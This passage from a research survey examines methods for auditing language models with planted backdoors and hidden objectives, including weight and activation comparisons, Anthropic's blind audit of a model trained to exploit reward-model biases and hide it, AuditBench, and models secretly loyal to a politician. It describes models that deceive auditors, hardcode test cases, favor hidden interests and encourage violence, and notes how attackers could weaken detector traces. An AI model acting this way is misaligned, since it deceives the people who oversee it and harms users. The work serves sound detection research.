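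These statistics depend heavily on the training recipe, and a threshold is useful only if the auditor can reproduce that recipe. Even with the recipe held constant, Lelle's measure may respond more to poisoned data than to a working backdoor. In adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked only 31 percent of the time on average, but the measure flagged all of them. Examples that contradict the rest of the data might enlarge the weight change whether or not they are malicious. A good test would include clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as the backdoor, and Bulut knows of no earlier weight-based detector that was tested this way.

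The two studies also differ on where the signal is. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoors concentrate the weight change in fewer directions. Lelle found that measures of concentration mostly did little better than chance, and concluded that the backdoor made the change larger across many matrices. The payloads may explain some of this difference. "HACKED" is a new output that the adapter has to learn, whereas Lelle's model already used the label "benign" and only had to misapply it. If that is right, even a fixed payload needn't leave a concentrated change.

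Neither study tested a hidden objective, and both assumed that the attacker wouldn't try to evade the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the adapter to spread its change more widely, which might make the backdoor less reliable.

Other researchers train models to describe weight differences in words, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a statistic. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) describes an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report how its behavior has changed, including behavior behind a trigger phrase. The models in *LoRAcles* take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. They had the best results on AuditBench when they came out and some success at describing triggers that depend on meaning. But they also hallucinate, and they report only the most prominent changes, so they could miss an objective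 that accounts for a small part of a fine-tune.

### Traces in activations on unrelated text

An auditor who has both models can also run them on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the text doesn't have to relate to the hidden behavior. They ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and, at each of the first five tokens, calculated

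δ_j = the average over texts of (h_j of the fine-tuned model − h_j of the original),

where h_j is the middle-layer activation at token j. They then interpreted δ_j in two ways. One method inserts it into a prompt that leads the model to name related tokens. The other adds a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cake.

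The test covered 33 models with four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on bad advice, six on a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one on a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 had to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, using the activation results and five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general purpose for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. For finer details, the figures were 30 percent and 1 percent.

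The model with a preference for cats is the most encouraging case for finding a disposition. It was trained only on number sequences, but the activation difference still pointed to cats, so the traces don't just repeat words from the training data. However, a preference for one animal is much simpler than an aim that calls for different actions in different situations.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example has the same theme, the model can improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ_j with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them.

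This explanation also suggests that an attacker could weaken the traces by adding ordinary text to the training data. When the researchers added 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts, the traces became much fainter. With equal amounts of each, the agents usually couldn't identify even the general topic. Adding the web texts also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

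The researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, so they suspect that narrow training makes model organisms unrealistically easy to interpret. The same doubt applies to weight comparisons, since most of the backdoored models in these studies also came from short, narrow fine-tunes. A developer who gave a model a hidden objective during broad training might leave much weaker evidence.

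### A trusted original and a late change

All these comparisons assume that the original model is clean. If a backdoor enters during pretraining, as the Latin trigger did in the Gaperon models, both models contain it and subtraction largely cancels it out of the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the singular value decomposition to a model's own weights, without an original for comparison. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

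The auditor's comparison version must also predate the hidden behavior, preferably with little other training separating it from the suspect model. Bulut's original model had already learned to write code, so the weight difference contained only the final update. Bulut also had clean fine-tunes made with the same settings as the suspect models. A supplier's customer might not be able to reproduce those fine-tunes.

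Minder and colleagues also tried a harder comparison, using the version of the model from before chat training, so that the difference included all of that training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. But the false facts were still added last, in a separate stage, so the experiment doesn't cover an objective that someone inside a company mixes into the chat training itself, or one added earlier and followed by months of other training. A company could look for such a change by comparing checkpoints saved during training, but an outside auditor usually has only the published base model and the finished one.

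## A blind audit of a model trained to please reward models

In most of these experiments, the people testing a detection method knew what the hidden behavior was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an audit in which the investigators didn't. The researchers trained a model to pursue one concealed aim through dozens of behaviors with no obvious connection, then gave it to four teams that knew neither the aim nor how the model had acquired it.

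### Reward models and their mistakes

The aim was to please reward models. Developers use these in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make a chatbot more helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

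P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A lead of two points means a predicted 88 percent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. The chatbot then trains on these scores, so it learns the reward model's mistakes along with people's real preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, note that such mistakes contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. A model that aimed only for a high score would usually behave like a helpful one, differing only where the reward model is wrong.

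Marks and colleagues invented the mistakes, which let them control what the model knew about those mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. A variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku first learned from synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper that lists 52 biases all reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate and Python variables named in a style that Python programmers avoid, and penalize advice to see a doctor. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding this is consistent with trying to please reward models, because they supposedly also severely penalize answers that admit to flaws in RLHF.

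### Five biases the model never practiced

The other five biases tested whether the model had a general aim. The model had read about them and exploited them, even though no training example rewarded it for doing so. Forty-seven separate habits wouldn't lead to this, since a habit of adding chocolate to recipes gives a model no reason to do something unrelated. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned to do whatever reward models favor and applied this to every bias it had read about.

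A December 2025 replication by Sheshadri and colleagues shows why the test was necessary. They repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with the same documents. For the second stage, they collected six answers to each prompt, scored each by the number of biases it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring. They then trained on these answers in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer in each pair relative to the lower-scoring one, made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers also strengthened the trained biases, but the model then exploited the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents alone.

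So a model can learn dozens of behaviors that please a reward model without picking up others that would also please it. The researchers suggest that the cause may lie in the training data and have little to do with the model's aims. They tried to remove every example to which a held-out bias applied, but their filter may have missed some in which the answer didn't exploit the bias. Fine-tuning on those answers would have taught the model not to exploit the held-out biases. DPO would have been less affected, because the worse answer in each pair usually exploited no biases either.

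The held-out test is strong evidence that the model did not learn 47 unconnected habits, but weaker evidence about what its aim is. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Trenton Bricken of Anthropic's interpretability team described a test that one of its auditing agents devised. The agent told the model that Stanford researchers had discovered that AIs love giving financial advice, then asked it about volcanoes. The model's answer included financial advice. Bricken concluded that the model does whatever AI models are found to do. That aim differs from getting a high score but would produce the same 52 behaviors.

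Another test separates the two interpretations a little better. Researchers put a news article in the prompt that attributed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. They checked whether the model's next answer catered to that preference. During training, the gap between catering to reward models and catering to other judges grew by 11 percentage points in the Claude model. This favors the reward-model interpretation, although the effect is modest. In the Llama replication, the gap was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

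### Four teams and three days

The teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find it. Bricken told Patel that both interpretability teams succeeded, one of them in 90 minutes.

The winners collectively used sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and searches of the training data. The interpretability tools gave them a place to start. According to Bricken, features for reward-model bias are among the most active on the token that marks the beginning of the model's turn. An investigator who notices them can search the training data for reward models and find the documents that explain all the odd behaviors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in these earlier audits depended crucially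 on access to the training data.

The fourth team's failure is weak evidence about black-box auditing. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. We also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because no team had only one of them. And Marks and colleagues didn't also run a game with a fixed-output backdoor, so we don't know how the same teams would have done at finding one.

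### Asking the model in different ways

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested individual techniques, this time knowing the model's hidden objective. Asking the model directly about its objective didn't work, as expected of a model trained to hide it. The replication is more detailed, because Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the model confessed at each stage of training.

The researchers used another model, Claude, as the interrogator. Claude planned how to extract a confession and pursued that plan over three turns. In some runs it could write the beginning of the model's answers, and in others it knew the list of biases. Before concealment training, the model often confessed. When Claude asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, the model blamed biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After concealment training, it called the format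 "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". The confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when Claude wrote the start of the answers or knew the biases. However, the researchers had used the same interrogation method to produce the concealment training examples, so the model had practiced resisting this kind of questioning.

Auditors can also avoid the assistant's role by having the model write the user's next message (user persona sampling) or continue plain text about an assistant (third person sampling). One third-person prompt mentions chocolate in recipes and stops just before naming the root cause. With the original model, 1.2 percent of user messages and 11.4 percent of third-person continuations revealed information about reward-model biases. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 user messages or 25 third-person continuations for a 95 percent chance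 that at least one reveals such information.

Neither technique worked on the replicated model. Sheshadri and colleagues drew 100 samples with third person sampling and found no revelations. At the original rate of 11.4 percent, the chance of that is less than one in 100,000, so the difference is real. For user persona sampling, 100 samples are too few to show a difference, because the original rate of 1.2 percent would produce no revelations about 30 percent of the time. Better concealment training may explain the change, but the replication also used a different base model and different training methods.

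Third person sampling can lead an auditor from one odd behavior to the model's aim. An auditor who has noticed only the chocolate can ask what causes it, and that cause also explains behaviors the auditor hasn't seen. An aim that produces many strange behaviors gives the auditor more chances to find a first clue than secret favoritism toward a supplier would.

### One feature behind many behaviors

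The replication also provides direct evidence of a shared internal state. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama model, so it had never processed the documents about reward models. They ran the prompts from their DPO data through the altered model, summed each feature's activation on the token that opens the model's turn, and examined the top 20 features. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it put a country's population in parentheses, recommended a movie, urged the user to vote or wrote a number with needless decimals. The same feature was also active on the Oxford study and on descriptions of the biases in the training documents.

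We would expect this from the argument for a shared representation, and a probe trained on only a few of the behaviors might have detected the others.

An auditor might not have known what the feature meant, though. In the original Llama model, it responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms, but also to text about machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues recognized its importance because they already knew about the biases, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't. They also didn't test whether suppressing the feature stops the behaviors, so it may accompany the behaviors without causing them.

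### Automated auditors

Human teams can audit the model blind only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often the agents succeed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes an investigator agent that can talk to the model, search its training data and examine its features. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. Many attempts failed because the agent fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

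That is about the rate four independent agents would achieve together if each succeeded 13 percent of the time and someone could always recognize the correct report. With many more than four agents, part of the difficulty is therefore telling the right explanation from the wrong ones. The rates may also overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model, since Anthropic used the same game to develop them. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data mattered most.

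In a new version of the game in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether agents could succeed without the training data. They gave them a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text. It consists of two modified copies of the audited model. The first, V, turns an activation h into a short description, and the second, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two train together to minimize

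the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

A description therefore has to preserve much of the information in the activation. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text so that the descriptions would start out readable.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with an NLA but no training data, the agents found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. These rates aren't comparable with the 13 percent from 2025, because the auditor, its software and the grading were different. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show an odd behavior, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations throughout the answer. Some descriptions labeled the behavior a known reward-model bias. NLAs also produce false claims,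 so an auditor has to look for recurring themes and confirm them in other ways.

The descriptions depended on the layer. Just before the middle of the model, they mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. Two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The model may first represent the general aim and then the particular action it calls for. If so, an auditor who looks only at later layers will find the varied behaviors but not the aim that connects them.

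### Finding the behaviors without the aim

The NLAs helped agents identify the model's aim but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviors they found. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got the opposite result on the Llama replication. They trained a single LoRA adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviors, so that any of those models would describe its own behavior when the adapter was added. When asked 100 general questions, the replicated model reported 16 of the 52 behaviors with the adapter and two without it. The 16 included one of the held-out behaviors, but the model never stated that it was trying to please reward models.

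The adapter may have omitted the shared aim because it was trained to report one behavior per model, with no examples of an aim that united many. An auditor who received the 16 reported behaviors would know that the model was strange, but couldn't predict the other 36 without knowing the common cause.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) asked the replicated model about a particular answer instead of its behavior in general. They trained an adapter that stays off while the model answers and then switches on to review the answer as an "honest persona". The adapter's training data contained none of the 52 biases. The table gives the share of answers that each reviewer classified correctly.

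| Reviewer | Answers that exploit a bias | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The replicated model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Unaltered Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The replicated model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

An unaltered Llama model flagged nearly half of the biased answers as odd just from reading them, although Dietz and colleagues describe the biases as invisible to outside reviewers. It had no information about the fictional biases behind those answers. The honest persona, by contrast, often attributed a detail it had included to its reward model's preferences. In many cases, it even listed its biases when Dietz and colleagues activated it in an empty conversation and prompted it to talk about itself.

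The honest persona benefited from a prompt that told it what kind of problem to look for, and from the researchers reporting the best of two to four prompts for each version. But a version whose training left out reward hacking, sycophancy and similar topics did equally well overall, so that version hadn't simply learned to recognize reward hacking from examples.

### An aim with a name

This model may be poor evidence that adaptive objectives leave a compact trace, because its training documents named the aim's central concept and tied every behavior to it. A model that came to seek high scores through trial and error might never encounter the claim that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Its behaviors could still have a common cause, but the model might not represent that cause as a distinct concept, and the auditor would have no such documents to find.

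Some of the results support this objection. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that also had data from the later training stages did worse because they mostly searched that data. In earlier audits, sparse autoencoders also did much better if they had been trained on the documents. Those trained on generic text had features for single behaviors, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias, and they didn't reliably help the agents. Sparse autoencoders may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

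The NLAs and the honest persona answer part of the objection, because they revealed the aim without giving the auditor any of the documents. But both are modified copies of a model trained on those documents, and they could describe the aim because the documents had supplied the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words. The feature in the replicated Llama model is better evidence for a shared state, because the autoencoder was trained on neither the documents nor the altered model. But the Llama model had still learned the connection from documents describing it.

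The behaviors were also less adaptive than those of a model freely pursuing an aim. Each bias is a simple rule that links a situation to an action, so the model mostly had to remember which rule applied rather than work out what would serve its aim. The test with new preferences in news articles came closer to requiring this reasoning, but the model could still read what to do in the article.

Rewarding a model for the same 47 behaviors without giving it the documents would test the objection directly. If the model generalized to other errors of the same reward model, auditors could check whether one internal state still preceded all the behaviors and whether an NLA could describe that state.

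## Automated audits of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors

AuditBench partly tests how much such documents help an auditor, because Sheshadri and colleagues taught every hidden behavior both with and without documents that describe it. The behaviors are simpler than the aim of pleasing reward models, but there are 14 of them, and AI agents audited each model more than 200 times. The researchers can therefore compare success rates across behaviors, tools and training methods, which a single contest between four human teams didn't allow.

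### Four versions of each behavior

All 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Half learned their behavior from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers saw PRISM-4 misbehave. These documents state the behavior plainly and often. The other half learned from 6,000 conversations. In 3,000 of these, a version of Claude playing PRISM-4 acts out the behavior without admitting to it. The rest are ordinary chats, which keep the model's other behavior normal.

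The researchers then trained each model to conceal its behavior, using one of two methods. The weaker method is supervised fine-tuning on answers rewritten to remove admissions. The stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also uses the original admissions as negative examples. Combining the two concealment methods with the two methods of teaching the behavior gives four versions of each behavior.

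In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before concealment training, models taught a hidden behavior through documents confessed to it on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models taught through conversations confessed on about 9 percent. After concealment training with KTO, the rates were about 2 and 1 percent, respectively. Even the 9 percent rate is surprising, because those models had seen only examples of the behavior but could sometimes describe it.

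### Ten guesses per audit

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far weaker than the best now available. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the target. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to at most ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The benchmark includes 16 audits of each model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648.

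This scoring is generous. The agent is told that its target has a planted behavior, and every target does have one, so it never has to decide whether a behavior is present. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. If the agent used all ten guesses every time and got exactly one right in each successful audit, a success rate of 35 percent would mean about 28 wrong guesses for every right one. A company that received these reports would have to check every guess. Some of the wrong guesses may even describe real faults, because the researchers didn't remove odd habits that Llama already had. An agent that listed the ten most common chatbot faults without talking to the model would probably get credit for detecting flattery.

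The researchers were stricter about detail, telling the agent to name the specific behavior and what triggers it, and warning that vague descriptions wouldn't count.

### Behaviors that are nearly always active

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits, close to the 37 percent in the first release. The success rate varied widely between behaviors. The table covers nine of the 14 behaviors. A total of 64 audits means 16 audits of each of the four versions.

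| Hidden behavior | What activates it | What the model does | Success with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Nearly any message | Compliments the user in a fitting way | High |
| Emotional bonding | Nearly any message | Steers the user toward attachment | High |
| Self-promotion | Nearly any message | Slants information in its own favor | High |
| Animal welfare | Requests that might harm animals | Withholds information | 60 of 64 |
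| Deference | Mistakes by the user | Agrees with them | 17 of 64 |
| Opposition to AI regulation | Discussion of specific laws | Expresses skepticism | 1 of 16 in one version |
| Secret loyalty | Discussion of policy | Subtly favors Russia's interests | Often not elicited |
| Contextual optimism | A user from Anthropic | Gives only positive feedback | Low |
| Data poisoning | Apparent requests for synthetic training data | Inserts coded messages about AI welfare | Often not elicited |

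The descriptions allow a rough placement on the two axes. Emotional bonding may have the greatest action breadth of the 14 behaviors, since almost any topic offers its own way to make a user attached. It also has very high activation breadth, and the agent finds it reliably. Contextual optimism and data poisoning act much more uniformly but in few situations, and the agent often sees no sign of them. Among these behaviors, broad activation helps the auditor a great deal, and broad action doesn't seem to cancel that advantage.

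The animal welfare models are an exception to the pattern. They act only on certain requests, yet the agent identified them in 94 percent of audits. AI legislation is not obviously a rarer subject than harm to animals, but the agent almost never reached it when auditing the version of the AI legislation model trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. An agent looking for misalignment may well ask about ethics early on and seldom ask about a particular bill.

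Repeating the audit can make up for some of this. At a rate of one success in 16, about 47 audits would give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct guess. But the auditor would then have up to 470 guesses and would still have to recognize the right one.

None of the 14 behaviors is triggered by a password or requires the model to judge whether it might be caught. AuditBench therefore covers intermediate cases better than the extremes, and researchers can't use it to directly compare a fixed-output backdoor with an objective the model pursues freely.

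### Many prompts at once

Three of the black-box tools use the usual ways around concealment training: written answer openings, user messages and raw text. None of them worked better than conversation when the agent operated the tool itself. They worked much better in what Sheshadri and colleagues call a scaffolded form, in which another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, following a hint if the agent gives one. The tool then runs all the prompts on the target and returns the results together.

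| Tool added to conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Written answer openings, user messages or raw text, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded answer openings | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded raw text | 58.0% |

Petri scored low partly because of what it tested for. The researchers ran it with its 106 standard instructions, many of which set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and gave the agent the 50 most suspicious transcripts. With these transcripts, the agent found deference in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but its successes with animal welfare fell from 60 audits to 37.

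### What white-box tools added

The five white-box tools include a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as though it were the last one, to see which tokens the model favors partway through its computation. Two others steer the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + α(h₊ − h₋).

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations at the end of two contrasting texts, and α sets the strength. One version contrasts an honest answer with a dishonest one. The other contrasts answer openings that invite a confession with ordinary openings.

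The fifth tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. The researchers gave the target 50 general prompts, such as a question about what it was not allowed to say. They took its activations halfway through the network and queried the oracle five times about each token. A filter removed incoherent answers, and the agent received the rest.

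The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on conversations with the weaker concealment training, the rate was about 34 percent with or without the tools. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. The oracles and the confession-based steering did best, while the autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit overall.

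The oracles' clearest success was in detecting opposition to AI regulation. In the version where conversation alone had succeeded in one of 16 audits, agents succeeded in 14 (88 percent) with an activation oracle and in eight with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, even though the prompts were general questions about the model's secrets. An agent that saw these features asked about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

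Even here, access to activations wasn't essential, since scaffolded answer openings and scaffolded raw text each succeeded in 15 of 16 audits. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, including the threshold for filtering the autoencoder's features, so its results may be somewhat better than an auditor could expect on a new model.

### When evidence doesn't help the agent

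The researchers also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a judge that knew the hidden behavior decided whether each piece of a tool's output pointed toward it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

Some of the gap arises because agents don't use the tools they have. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. Agents that had to run the tool themselves succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on behaviors that the scaffolded version found reliably in document-trained models. When agents could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

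A tool can also distract the agent from better questions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, Petri lowered the agent's success rate by five percentage points.

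Steering toward honesty lowered it by 11 points on the same models, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The steering direction comes from two texts in which a user asks an assistant whether it is designed to dismiss people's serious concerns. The assistant honestly admits that it is in one text and dishonestly denies it in the other. The direction may therefore represent confessing as much as honesty, and steering a model along it might make the model confess to faults whether or not it has them.

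In other audits, the agent had good evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. When a programming problem is impossible, one group of models hardcodes the test cases, writing code that returns the expected answers and presenting it as a full solution. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Another group becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

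These failures matter for what counts as "detectable", because an auditor has to think of a hypothesis before testing it, while a judge who knows the answer only has to confirm a match. Experiments in which researchers inspect a tool's output for a behavior they planted will therefore tend to overstate what a blind auditor would learn from it. A stronger agent could close part of this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

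### The model that praises only Anthropic researchers

Contextual optimism is the closest of these behaviors to a backdoor with a trigger that depends on meaning. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent that doesn't mention Anthropic can talk to the model for any length of time without seeing the behavior, and conversation alone rarely exposed it.

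None of the white-box tools helped. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all read activations from the same general prompts, which were unlikely to trigger the computation behind the model's special treatment. Similarly, a probe caught the Bird Labs model's false denials only when the prompt identified the user as a business customer.

The scaffolded user messages tool revealed the trigger by having the model write what the user would say next in many short contexts. Some of the invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent noticed this, asked for feedback while claiming to work at different AI companies, and found that the model gave unqualified praise only when the agent claimed to work at Anthropic. Among models with the weaker concealment training, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits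 of the conversation-trained one.

The second result is more surprising because the researchers had trained that model only on the assistant's half of each conversation. Learning to answer Anthropic researchers seems to have made the model more likely to write as if it were one. Microsoft's scanner uses a related leak to find short text triggers, but here the leak revealed a trigger with no fixed wording.

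The payload made the last step easy because the agent, once it suspected that Anthropic mattered, could ask for feedback on the same work under two affiliations and compare the answers. If the model had instead served Anthropic's interests in a different way in each conversation, the agent would have gotten the same clue from the invented users but needed many more comparisons to work out what it meant.

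### The same behavior, taught differently

The training method made a larger difference than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of models taught by documents with the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2 percent of audits of models taught by conversations with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors and base model, and the same agent audited them. In the KTO group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with conversation alone. The best tool improved on conversation alone by 2.1 percentage points, or about five audits out of 224.

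Scaffolded raw text shows the effect of documents most clearly. It succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits of document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6 percent of those with KTO. Since its average over all four equal-sized groups was 58.0 percent, its average on the two conversation-trained groups must have been about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31 percent.

This is likely because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 can continue other documents about PRISM-4. KTO taught these models to stop confessing when responding as an assistant, but they kept most of this ability. A low confession rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a model hides its behavior.

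Comparing weights gives a similar pattern. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that keeping the dominant direction of each weight difference worked much better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models, but hardly better than the baseline on the conversation-trained ones. A black-box method in the same paper, adversarial decoding, performed about as well. It exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions and those of a reference model, which makes the output include words that the fine-tuned model would otherwise rarely write. The reference can be the original model or a version prompted to be safe.

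These results strengthen the suspicion that the model trained to please reward models was easier to audit because it was trained on documents, but they don't show which property of the documents is responsible. The document-trained models received far more examples, and those examples named the behavior. Half of the conversations used to train the other models were ordinary chats, and Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

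The effect confounds comparisons between studies. Suppose one group trains a fixed-output backdoor on example conversations and another uses documents to teach a model a hidden aim. If auditors find the aim more often, the reason could be the aim or the documents, and a difference as large as the one between 22 and 51 percent could arise with no difference in behavior. Studies also differ in concealment training. Anthropic's sleeper agents and most of the later backdoored models had none, while the model trained to please reward models practiced resisting interrogation. A method's success against one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it would work against another.

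Newer tools score higher but have not removed this difficulty. With the same agent, the introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues outperformed every white-box and black-box method that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. But all of AuditBench's models come from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the models' training data and pipeline, so other researchers could add a password-triggered backdoor and an open-ended aim to each of the four groups and audit both under the same conditions.

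## Black-box audits of models secretly loyal to a politician

A May 2026 study by Lamerton and Roger comes closer to such a comparison. They used the same method to train models with a secret loyalty and a model with a fixed-output backdoor. But they audited only the loyal models, and the audits nearly always failed unless the auditor already knew whom the model was loyal to.

### What the models do

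Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician, whom their paper doesn't name. If a user seems ready to take extreme action that would help this politician, such as violence or sabotage, the model encourages the user and may suggest practical steps. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. The training data consisted of about 60,000 invented conversations. In roughly a third of these, the model refuses to help because the user either isn't extreme or supports someone else.

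In new conversations that called for the loyalty, the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters acted on it about 70 percent of the time. They held back in 97.5 to 98.5 percent of conversations in which the user wasn't extreme, and in 99 to 100 percent of conversations about another politician. A fourth model, trained without the refusals, acted on the loyalty more often (77 percent) but held back in only 78 percent of the conversations with users who weren't extreme and 81 percent of those about another politician.

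Lamerton and Roger describe the behaviors as "pre-defined rather than freely chosen" in an earlier account of the work. The wording changes with the conversation, but the type of act is always the same and flagrant. These models are therefore close to an ordinary backdoor on the two axes. The AuditBench model that subtly favors Russia acts on a wider range of subjects, and its actions are harder to recognize.

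### Five levels of auditor knowledge

How well an audit works depends on what the auditor knows at the start, so Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of auditor knowledge and wrote separate prompts for each. They used five static methods, meaning that the prompts didn't adapt to the model's answers. Four were direct questions, pre-written openings for the model's answers, raw text, and conversations in which the model also wrote the user's messages. In the fifth, the auditor wrote the first words of a hidden notepad in which the model planned its reply.

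Each method produced 30 replies per model and level. A judge model flagged suspicious replies, and the researchers checked every flag by hand. About a third of the flags were wrong. The table covers the four models described above.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best method on any model | All five methods, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
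| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 17% | 3–6% |
| 5 | Everything | 33% | 5–17% |

None of the 1,800 replies at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. This seems most surprising at level three, where the auditors knew exactly what kind of user would trigger it. But they mentioned such users in their prompts instead of posing as one, so the model could reveal its loyalty only by describing it. A description counted as a detection only if it named the politician, the user's extreme views and the encouragement of extreme acts.

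The static methods may also have tested the models' ability to describe their loyalty more than their tendency to conceal it. None of the three kinds of training conversation dealt with the model's own motives, and the AuditBench models trained on conversations seldom described their behavior even before concealment training.

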